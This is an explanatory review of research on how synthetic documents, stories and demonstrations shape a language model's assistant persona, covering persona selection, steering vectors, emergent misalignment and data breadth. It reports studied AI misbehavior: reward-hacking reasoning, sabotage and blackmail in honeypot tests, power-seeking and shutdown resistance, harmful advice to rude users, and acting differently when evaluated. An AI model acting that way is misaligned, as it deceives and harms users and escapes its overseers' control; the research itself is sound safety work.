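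The models' reasoning changed more than their actions did. They could write private notes before answering, and the share of notes about maximizing reward rose from 0.1% to 4.5% in the Haiku model after the first set. Recall can be mistaken for a trait in these notes. In the smallest model, many of the apparent cases only repeated facts from the documents that had no bearing on the task.

Ducky's documents alone had no such effect, and the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Hu and colleagues described Claude by name, while Hahm and colleagues described invented characters. In two of Hahm and colleagues' three cases, the writing instructions included the claim that general AI assistants lack the character's interests, and training an assistant on such text gives it no reason to change its behavior.

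The tests also provided different cues. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to list possible political donors and was warned that only the number of names and their financial capacity would count. This resembles the situation in the documents, where Claude has a score to maximize. A question about a favorite tree contains nothing that points to Acaciawl.

The amount of text differed even more. Hu and colleagues trained their models three times over on a first set of 150 million tokens, while Ducky's documents came to less than half a million words and were used once. Hu and colleagues also used base models, while Hahm and colleagues retrained finished assistants. The effects in Hu and colleagues' tests were small shifts in something the models already did occasionally. A rise of three percentage points would be about three more answers out of the hundred in Hahm and colleagues'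 test.

Neither team varied only the subject of the documents, so their results can't separate these explanations. Two other findings suggest that identity matters. In one, cited in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents saying that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The trained model needed no demonstrations to pick up this behavior, but it added type hints only when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

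Kutasov and colleagues ran a honeypot test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when its name was Claude. The name Claude had apparently become a cue for the character that Anthropic had trained.

But a description doesn't have to name the model to affect its behavior. The same researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs that behave well, followed by generic chat training, and the model misbehaved less in honeypot tests. The stories were evidence about how AIs in general behave, and an AI assistant is an AI. The documents about Acaciawl, by contrast, described ordinary AI assistants as lacking the trait. A description may therefore affect an assistant's behavior to the extent that the model's training supports grouping the assistant with the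 characters described.

Realistic post-training almost entirely removed the most harmful behaviors caused by the reward-hacking documents and made the remaining effects much smaller. In one further experiment, though, the description seems to have persisted without affecting the models' reasoning much until a cue brought it out, as with Ducky. After ordinary helpfulness training, all of Hu and colleagues' models rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that accepted cheating. All the models began to cheat more, but those that had been trained on documents about a cheating Claude were far more likely to reason about maximizing their reward.

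### Recall and conduct

Developers often check a description by asking the trained model about it, but researchers at Google DeepMind found that this can mislead. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents set in a world where Gemini has certain good traits, then asked it open questions such as "What are three important values?" A grader scored how well each point in the reply matched one of the traits. Early models improved on this test but didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioral tests, but the researchers had changed many things about the documents without testing each change separately, so it isn't clear which changes helped.

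A model's behavior can be misleading too. Some of Google DeepMind's tests measured whether a model would break rules while using software tools. Training sometimes damaged a model's ability to use tools at all. A model that can't use a tool may invent an excuse for not using it, which can look like a principled refusal.

Kutasov and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result when they compared many experimental models trained on different mixtures of documents about Claude's constitution. The models that recalled the constitution best also gave the best answers to open-ended questions about values and did best on the blackmail test. The researchers conclude that the models had to some extent internalized the text instead of just memorizing it.

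The two results are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' models differed in how much text they had read, and reading more could have improved both recall and conduct without one causing the other. All of them had also gone through some chat training after the documents. Google DeepMind's early models show that a model can recall a description before it acts on it. Kutasov and colleagues also report, but don't explain, that reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on open-ended alignment questions. Good recall is probably necessary for acting on a description, at least when the model has no demonstrations to copy, but it isn't sufficient.

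The same researchers found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. The advantage was much smaller on the open-ended questions, which are closer to a test of behavior. The researchers suspect that a model trained on such chats may learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about the subject, instead of learning that the answers are true.

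Even after good demonstrations of answers in line with the constitution, these models still gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and their own. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully identified with the Claude character. If so, "What does Claude think?" mainly tests recall, while "What do you think?" also tests whether the model applies the description to itself. A developer could ask both questions about every trait, and a large difference between the answers would suggest that the description needs a stronger cue.

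A model can also show a trait without being able to report it. Anthropic reports that in the *AuditBench* experiments on hidden behaviors, before any training to conceal the behavior, models trained on documents admitted to it in about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on example conversations did so in only about 9%.

Self-reports are weak evidence even when nobody has trained a model to hide anything. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that a model's reports about its own behavior predict other models' behavior nearly as well as they predict its own, and attributes this to a general picture of AI assistants that models learn from text. The researchers also trained four base models on records of the models' own measured behavior. The models learned to predict that behavior, but the training also changed it, so a self-description that matched the records could already be out of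 date.

### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation, the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, and to do this well it has to represent their traits. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on an answer shifts the model toward the kinds of character that would plausibly have given it, including their other traits.

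In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, training works like updating probabilities on evidence. Ducky can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that after the documents, the model gives odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant is Ducky and not an ordinary assistant. Ducky always explains science like a rubber duck, and an ordinary assistant does so once in a thousand answers. To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio of these two probabilities:

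(1 / 999) × (1 / 0.001) ≈ 1

After one rubber-duck answer, the two possibilities are about equally likely, and after a second, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of Ducky. The model then discourages friendships too, because Ducky does. This depends on the documents, since without them the model has no Ducky to choose. Training on science explanations in the style of Mickey Mouse lowers the odds of Ducky, because Ducky never explains science that way.

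This calculation predicts that 1,000 examples would make the second trait nearly certain, but in most cases it wasn't. One possible reason is that a third candidate, an ordinary assistant that someone has asked to talk like a duck, fits the examples just as well. No number of rubber-duck answers can distinguish this candidate from Ducky. An instruction in the prompt makes it even more plausible, which may be why instructions brought out the second trait only about half the time. To distinguish the two, the developer would have to demonstrate something that only Ducky would do.

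Some of the best evidence for the account comes from an experiment with insecure code. Training a model to write code with hidden weaknesses can make it express malicious wishes in unrelated conversations. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns nearly identical answers but does not turn malicious. Marks and colleagues explain that the request makes writing insecure code a sign of an obedient character rather than a malicious one.

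Hahm and colleagues used the persona selection model to predict couplings before they tested for them, which counts in its favor. But the model can also fit many results after the fact. For example, when Ducky's voice failed to appear, one could say the demonstrations fitted some other manipulative companion better, and nothing in the data would contradict this.

Marks and colleagues themselves doubt that the Assistant character explains everything a model does. In one test, the Assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote in a user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user flipping a coin, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model showed no strong preference in tests of this kind.

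### Adding one vector

A second account concerns what training changes inside the network. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* trained Gemma 3 12B with adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. In one task, the model learned to choose the safe option in scenarios that never used the word "safe". Afterward it could report that it was cautious. In other tasks, it learned to identify a city from its distances to other places, or a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs.

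The researchers then took an adapter in a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the model's activity at each of 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared each pair of vectors by cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 or −1 if two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1. The adapter added roughly the same vector whatever text the model was processing, so in effect it had become a steering vector.

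Steering vectors trained from scratch worked at least as well as the adapters in these tasks. For the cautious model, the words most closely associated with the adapter's vector included "lowering", "reductions" and "cautious". The researchers suggest that the original model already has a representation of caution that many other parts of the network use. Training would then only have to find a vector that activates this representation, which would change both the model's behavior and its description of itself.

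The two accounts are fairly compatible. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that traits such as flattery correspond to directions in a model's activity, and that prompts and training both move the model along those directions. Choosing a character could be the same as adding a vector. On this view, training on rubber-duck answers adds a "duck" vector, which leads to Ducky's other habits once the documents have connected those habits with rubber-duck answers.

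The simplest version of this idea doesn't survive Hahm and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the documents had merely made the vectors for the two traits point in similar directions. Steering toward one would then automatically be steering toward the other. The researchers tested this by subtracting from the first vector the part that pointed along the second:

v₁ − ((v₁ · v₂) / |v₂|²) v₂

Although the remaining vector has no component in the direction of the second trait, it still brought out that trait in up to 60–80% of answers, depending on the character. The two traits must therefore be connected at least partly through how later layers process the first.

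There are other reasons for caution. The work on Gemma tested choices, cities and functions, not character descriptions. For the cities and functions, the trained steering vector was applied only at the code name in the prompt, so it too depended on a cue. Adapters on all the layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning in those two tasks, and Hahm and colleagues' document training changed all of the model's weights. Retraining the vector from a different random start gave a noticeably different one, so there is no single "London" vector.

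Training on documents also leaves a constant vector in a model's activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on documents about false facts, with the same models before finetuning. The average difference in activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web text indicated the subject of the documents. Adding an amplified version of this difference to a model trained on false facts about cakes made it answer unrelated requests with recipes and baking manuals. This is a tendency to bring up a topic, which is different from acting on what the documents claim about it.

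Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this vector, but in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well. Hahm and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts. This may have kept their models from constantly talking about ducks, but it may also have removed some of the change that would have affected behavior without a cue.

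## How little is enough when the model already knows such a character?

Hahm and colleagues invented Ducky, so a model could learn only from their documents that someone who talks like a rubber duck also discourages friendships. Models can learn about other characters during pretraining. Pretraining text includes letters, novels and textbooks from the nineteenth century, so a model trained on it has already learned a good deal about how people wrote then and what they believed.

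In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues used very slight hints to bring out a character the model already knew. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it took on a nineteenth-century persona in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues mention that it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. Bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the period.

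### Small sets of ordinary examples

One case doesn't show how often such hints work. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but bring out an unrelated behavior. One of the eight target behaviors was answering as if it were the nineteenth century. In one method, a language model describes a possible dataset and then writes it. The researchers train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the result and test it. They keep the most successful descriptions, have the language model alter them slightly, and repeat. Their methods produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 still raised the target behavior above its usual rate when a stronger model graded the answers again.

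The researchers then trained five other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on every set. Of the nineteenth-century sets, 85% worked on all five models, compared with 72% of the sets across all eight behaviors. A set that worked only because of some peculiarity of the first model would probably have failed on the others. The models do share a large amount of pretraining text, including text about the nineteenth century.

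However, the researchers kept the sets of 150 ordinary examples that worked, so a typical set of that kind and size probably has no such effect. Even the chosen sets often raised the behavior only modestly. Some lost their effect when the researchers repeated the training, so they had not settled the behavior. Betley and colleagues had also noticed this instability.

Not every new behavior comes from a character. Of 64 sets that Ye and colleagues examined more closely, 67% made the model resist shutdown, though only eight targeted this behavior. The researchers think that the original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal, and that the training simply made it more willing to engage with them.

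It is also easy to get a model to answer as a particular historical figure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) put up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a figure's life in the prompt, without naming the figure. The more of these facts the prompt contained, the more often the model answered as that person.

In another condition, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the figure's voice. Afterward it answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 98.4% of the time. Little of this was due to the training, because the test also included a prompt describing the figure, and that prompt alone produced 100%. The effect of training was clearer on open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated how well these answers fitted the character, and the average rating rose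 from 59 to 87 out of 100.

The model easily dropped these characters when challenged. In one test, the researchers had the model start from a false claim that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagree. The model trained on 300 answers defended such claims 14% of the time. A more thorough procedure raised this to 62%. It started from a short written account of the figure's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers in character to its ordinary ones, and then added self-descriptions in the figure's voice. The two procedures differ in too many ways to tell whether the amount of text caused the improvement. Still, a familiar character that takes a few hundred examples to bring out may need much more before it withstands a challenge.

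### A new habit for a familiar kind of helper

Most developers want a familiar kind of character with a few unfamiliar traits, which falls between Ducky and Darwin. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with such characters, using short stories about people. In each story, one person asks another for advice on an everyday matter such as planning a trip. Usually both stay polite and the advice is good. In some stories, though, the person asking suddenly turns insulting, and the helper stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

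The researchers generated 6,000 stories from 140 everyday situations and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce them when a user asked for a story. All the characters were human. They then tested the model as an ordinary assistant in twelve new situations involving medicine, coding, finance, home safety, cooking and paperwork, with another model playing the user.

A model trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which (1.7%) showed a helper turning harmful, gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which the user insulted it. It never did so with users who stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of users who insulted it.

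More stories of this kind raised the rate, but not in proportion to their number. The table below gives results for rude users. It counts only severely harmful advice for GPT-4.1, a stricter standard than the one used for the 16% figure, and all harmful advice for a second model, Kimi-K2.6.

| Stories with a harmful helper, out of 6,000 | GPT-4.1, severely harmful | Kimi-K2.6, any harmful |
|---|---|---|
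| 0 | close to 0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| 2,000 | 27.5% | 59.9% |

Twenty times as many stories produced about three times as much harmful advice.

Some of this may have another cause. An insult can look like a rejection of the assistant's earlier advice, so a model that takes the advice back may only be giving in to the user. The researchers therefore wrote four fixed conversations in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a serious allergic reaction to the painkiller naproxen and later asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen.

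After an insult, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 2,000 harmful stories recommended the dangerous option in 8% to 64% of its answers, depending on the conversation. The one trained on 100 stayed near zero in all four conversations. Kimi-K2.6 trained on 100 stories recommended it in 3% to 22% of answers, but in the naproxen conversation, even a version trained on no harmful stories did so 13% of the time. A hundred harmful stories can evidently produce the behavior, but not reliably.

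The other 5,900 stories may also have contributed, since they showed the same kind of helper giving good advice to polite people, and the researchers did not train a model on the 100 stories alone. Even so, those 100 stories total at most about 100,000 words. Ducky's documents were several times as long in total and did not bring out his habits without a cue. The insult served as a cue in these tests, but the helper in the stories also behaves much like an assistant, and that similarity may matter more.

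### Resemblance to the assistant

To measure the effect of resemblance, the researchers gave different kinds of character different pointless habits. In one set of 4,000 stories, a helpful character starts talking about bees when someone tells it not to do something, such as edit a draft. In another 4,000, a dismissive character responds to the same kind of instruction by talking about crows. Half the stories in each set contain no such instruction. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on both sets together, then gave the assistant a similar instruction in an ordinary chat and checked which animal it mentioned. They also repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

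The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smallest, about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was a polite person who asks for help instead of giving it.

The model had learned both habits. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, it favored the dismissive character's animal. In another experiment, the rival was a sarcastic character who used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one, the rival's habit became more common, and with all three the helpful character's habit almost disappeared. How closely the prompt resembles each character affects which habit appears, so testing only the default assistant could miss a habit the model has learned for another character.

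The researchers found much the same pattern in a base model. They prompted it with sample dialogues featuring either a helpful AI or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful AI mostly picked up habits from helpful characters in the stories, and Fred from dismissive and sarcastic ones. When they mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data, the habits transferred substantially less, so the rates measured with stories alone may not hold for a developer who adds a few stories to a very large training run.

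Resemblance can also involve qualities that nobody deliberately trained into the assistant. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, for example on the helper's sweatshirt or mug, and filled it with either an elite university such as Yale or a less selective one such as Wichita State. When someone was confused, one group of helpers talked about otters and the other talked about octopuses. The researchers tested both ways of assigning the animals. On average, GPT-4.1 picked up the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%.

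Opinions transferred in the same way. In another set of stories, some characters argued for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today. The trained assistant sided with future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when the elite characters had done so, and in 21.1% when they had taken the opposite side.

*Story Imprinting* suggests as an explanation that the assistant, as an expert on many technical subjects, already resembles the graduates of such universities in the model's internal representation. The prestige of the sources seems a less likely explanation, because when Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models, the credibility of the people behind a claim made little difference to whether a model treated the claim as true.

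A name can have a similar effect. In the cancer-research test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under names other than Claude, though its rate of misbehavior was still quite high under that name. Kutasov and colleagues trace this behavior to gaps in its safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in a scenario with tools, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned to expect of an AI from pretraining text, much of it science fiction. If this explanation is right, a description of a well-behaved assistant has to supply a new character and also compete with familiar ones.

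The persona active during training also affects how widely a learned behavior spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behavior learned under one system prompt spreads less to other prompts the further the training prompt's persona is from the default assistant. Bringing the two personas closer together made behaviors trained afterward spread more widely.

### Selecting a character or building one

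When a model can already represent a character, a developer can select it through training that makes the model more likely to act as that character. The training data then only has to identify the character, and its other traits follow. Otherwise, the developer has to build the character with text that supplies its traits and the links between them.

The most direct way to tell whether training selected a character or built one is to look for traits that appear nowhere in the training data. The model trained on bird names also gave the right number of states for the period, so Betley and colleagues had selected something it already knew. With Ducky, the documents had to supply the character before the model could select it. The bees are a mixed case because the helpful character was familiar but the habit was new. They fit the view in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) that post-training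 assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than adopting one whole.

Looking inside the model can also help, because a character that training selects should already have left some trace there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that steering vectors for several traits formed within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and could still steer the finished assistant. The traits differed in when they appeared and how strong they became, and those that were common and simple in the pretraining text had an advantage.

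Similar evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that strongly affects this behavior. Marks and colleagues point out that the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

The speed of a change is weaker evidence that the model already knew the character. Small amounts of harmless data can reverse emergent misalignment, as we would expect if the model still had its old character to return to. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned and recovered over repeated rounds of training, and concludes that surface properties of the training data may partly explain these changes.

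Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment involves a change of character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far test prompts lay from the center of the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. On this account, the model is only extending what it learned to similar prompts. If so, a developer would gain little from the model's knowledge of a character and would need training examples close to the situations that matter.

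Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful training strengthens features linked to deceptive and manipulative personas. But text on a relevant subject was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of language models, was also important. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, a general loss of consistency could partly explain why the model seems to select a darker character. The paper tests for this by having the model play many characters and comparing their answers to a questionnaire.

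Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide some evidence for both sides. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the rates of the trait roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and α and β are roughly the same for all the models. Longer training mostly moved a model further along the line, so the trait spread more because the model had learned it better on the trained subject.

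Flattery appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, as expected if the model had become a flatterer. Unsafe advice spread less, and how much it spread depended on the subjects, which fits better with an effect of how close they were to the trained one. Pretraining data presumably includes both flatterers and bad advisers, so familiarity alone can't explain how far a trait spreads.

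*Story Imprinting* raises a different difficulty for the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Stories about two people discussing a draft are not direct evidence about the assistant. Hardly anyone in pretraining text responds to an instruction by talking about bees, so the language model had no such character to select. The paper proposes instead that the language model matches patterns in its own internal state. If its state after an insult in a chat resembles its state after an insult in a story, whatever followed the insult in the story becomes more likely in the chat.

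The conflict is probably milder than it appears. Marks and colleagues say that post-training refines the assistant as well as selecting it, and they recommend training on stories about admirable AIs. If a model groups the assistant with polite, knowledgeable helpers, stories about such people are also indirect evidence about the assistant. Another result is harder to explain. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not affect the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. The model has learned that the assistant is an AI, so under the persona selection model, stories about AIs should affect it more.

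None of these experiments directly compares selecting a character the model already knows with building a new one. Such a comparison would train the same model on equal numbers of similar examples about a well-known figure and a matched invented one, then check for traits that neither set mentions. These experiments differ in the model, the kind of text and the behavior, so the 150 answers that brought out nineteenth-century behavior and the 1,000 documents that introduced Ducky don't reliably show how much data selecting takes relative to building.

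Some of an assistant's traits probably take more text to establish than others. Conscientious people who admit their mistakes are common in books and on the web, so a model probably needs little text to act like one. Marks and colleagues expect more difficulty with traits that few people or fictional characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies of oneself. They recommend adding characters with these traits to the training data.

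## Does covering more kinds of situation help more than adding text?

A developer who has to build an unfamiliar trait and has room for more text can cover the same situations again or add new kinds of situation. For Orrin, the invented assistant that reports its own errors, that could mean a hundred more memos about wrong totals, or memos about forged receipts, colleagues' mistakes and impatient managers. Few experiments separate the effects of these two options, and most that come close train on example conversations or rewards instead of descriptions.

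### A large set near the test and a small set far from it

Kutasov and colleagues made one such comparison while trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypot tests, where it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Their first training set imitated the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and the researchers trained the model on answers in which the assistant behaved well. With the best version of these answers, training on about 30 million tokens lowered the rate to about 3%, and about 85 million lowered it to about 1%.

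In the second set, users ask for advice about situations where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. In one example, a security architect at a power grid wants to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up the approval process instead. The user faces the dilemma in these conversations, unlike in a honeypot test, where the AI faces it and must act.

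A model trained on three million tokens of advice did as well on the honeypot tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of imitations of those tests. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of bad behavior. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on imitation honeypots and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on imitations of a test also makes the test less useful for detecting a problem that remains in other situations.

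The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the two sets also differ in subject, in who faces the dilemma, and in how the researchers improved the answers, which had a large effect of its own. The researchers also didn't measure how varied either set was. The comparison is still evidence against simply collecting as much data as possible that resembles the test.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, came closer to varying the amount of text alone. They had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write its own training dilemmas from a statement of values. The model wrote 935 short scenarios, then expanded each into up to eight pairs of detailed tasks. They trained the model on its best answers and tested it on three kinds of bad behavior. The table's first results column gives the average rate of blackmail, leaking and murder by an email assistant facing replacement. The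 second scores how far the model carried out harmful requests using tools, and the third gives the share of situations in which it pursued power-seeking goals, such as evading shutdown.

| Task pairs per scenario | Misbehavior when facing replacement | Harmful tool use (0–100) | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.1% | 22.6 | 56.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 16.0 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 16.3 | 17.1% |
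| 4 | 3.3% | 15.9 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 14.8 | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first task pair per scenario, fewer than 2,000 prompts in all. A second pair helped on the replacement test, but after that, more text on the same scenarios made little difference. By then the replacement test showed hardly any misbehavior left to remove, but the other two measures still had plenty of room to improve and barely changed. The larger sets also involved more training, since the model went through each set once.

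This is good evidence that further rewriting of the same scenarios soon adds little. But Zhang and colleagues never varied the number of scenarios, so 2,000 might have done no better than 935.

A much larger but less controlled comparison also found little benefit from more data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods for problems such as hallucination and social bias. Across 1,449 methods with a known training-set size, the better methods for a given problem generally did not use more data. For seven of the problems, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.12 to +0.11. The methods differed in many other ways, though, so adding data to any one of them might still have helped.

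### Topics, settings and characters

Situations can differ in the topic of the conversation or in its setting, such as whether the model has tools and what instructions it starts with. Kutasov and colleagues varied the setting while keeping the users' requests the same. Their reinforcement learning tasks already covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), with little or no system prompt. The researchers added definitions of tools that were never useful for the request and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that would make it acceptable to help.

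Mixing these altered tasks with the originals made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. The researchers call the effect "small but significant" when describing the experiment, but their introduction says the training substantially reduced misbehavior. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible. The users' messages stayed the same, so new topics probably don't explain the gain.

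*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that a wide range of topics is essential. The researchers wrote conversations for 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. The same trait could look quite different from field to field. For example, planning for things to go wrong meant managing withdrawal from a medication in one conversation and releasing a risky software update in stages in another. The researchers replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared the model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside tests and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on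 average across all 53.

They then restricted the 5% to health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which measures whether the model avoids cheating on impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the opposite experiment, a model whose conversations excluded health and science improved on tests of health and mental health.

So conversations from one field can be enough for a trait to spread to other fields. More fields may still help, since Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report comparing health conversations with conversations from all 12 fields on the same tests. The health conversations may also have covered many of the traits, even though they covered only one subject.

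The health conversations, the advice conversations and the dilemmas in *SIGMA* all require the model to weigh competing considerations, and a simple refusal is rarely the right answer. This may matter more than their topics. None of the three mainly trains tool use, yet all of them improved behavior in tests with tools. Anthropic's earlier tasks covered many topics but mostly posed the same problem, a harmful request that the model should turn down. Training on varied conflicts may explain the difference, but no one has tested this by varying only the conflicts.

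A developer could also vary the characters. In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could play any character a user invents. They generated about 20,000 character profiles, each with a name, age, appearance, history and personality, and about 306,000 answers in those characters' voices. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer with the relevant profile in its prompt and tested it on 200 other characters.

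On the full test, the average score rose from 4.45 to 4.52 out of 5. The researchers say that having many diverse characters helps, but they never trained on fewer characters. Instead, they increased the number of user requests from about 52,000 to 102,000, using nearly all the characters both times. The score on a shorter test stayed at 4.66. When they started from the base model, the score fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.61. They suspect that the added requests were too complex for the base model.

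*OpenCharacter* is therefore weak evidence about whether breadth of any kind helps. It also tests how well a model plays a character whose profile is in the prompt, which is different from having a settled character. A model that can play 20,000 characters on request may be no better at keeping to one when the prompt doesn't supply a profile.

### What carries over to descriptions

All the experiments so far vary demonstrations or rewarded answers. A demonstration gives the model practice at behaving a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whereas a description leaves the model to recall the trait and apply it. The range of situations might therefore matter more or less for descriptions than for demonstrations. The closest experiments with documents are about facts.

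Slocum and colleagues tested document variety by changing the number of distinct generation prompts while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. The number of prompts made little difference when the researchers asked the model directly about the implanted fact, but a large difference when the model had to infer the fact's consequences. For example, if cakes bake at 450°F, ovens should wear out sooner and bakeries should spend more on maintaining them. A developer who only asks a model to describe Orrin could therefore miss most of the benefit of varied documents.

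Another experiment kept the amount of training constant and varied the number of distinct documents. For the more plausible claims, training on 2,000 documents about 20 times each worked as well as training on 40,000 once each. But for one false claim that blatantly contradicted the model's knowledge, the model's agreement fell from 80% to 50% with the smaller set. Distinct documents may matter most for content that is hard to train into a model. No one has tested this with character descriptions, but if it applies to traits, a thousand documents could be enough to teach an assistant to admit mistakes, while teaching it to be indifferent to being switched off would need many more distinct ones.

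*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found diminishing returns from adding synthetic documents and attributed them to a lack of variety. Some common ways of generating documents vary the style but keep returning to the same topics, while another covers more topics in much the same style. To vary both, the researchers gave the writing model a specific question each time and asked for a document that would help answer it. When they combined this with the paper's main training method, each doubling of the amount of text raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

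For Orrin, the questions could be "What happens if the client has already paid?" or "Does Orrin correct an error that nobody would ever find?" Answering these produces different events, while asking for another podcast about Orrin may only produce the same events in a new voice. However, the experiment tested knowledge rather than behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence from actual character descriptions. They compared documents that describe Claude, documents that describe AIs in general, and documents claiming that an AI that follows one part of the constitution also follows the others. The most effective documents resembled ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report. The researchers think the variety of formats contributed, but the documents also differed in content, so this is only a plausible explanation.

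Overall, new content helped more than further versions of the same content in both the document and the demonstration experiments. The experiments provide little evidence about which new situations to choose.

### How a large set can be narrow

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. They generated examples of it doing so, and each looked reasonable. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

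In every one of those examples, asking was the right thing to do. The updating calculation used earlier for Ducky shows how this can go wrong. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant always asks for clarification, as opposed to asking only when it needs to. A sensible assistant would ask in 95% of the unclear cases and make a reasonable guess in the rest. An assistant that always asks would ask in 100%. Each example of asking then slightly favors the second assistant, and after 200 examples the odds are

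(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 0.95)²⁰⁰ ≈ 29

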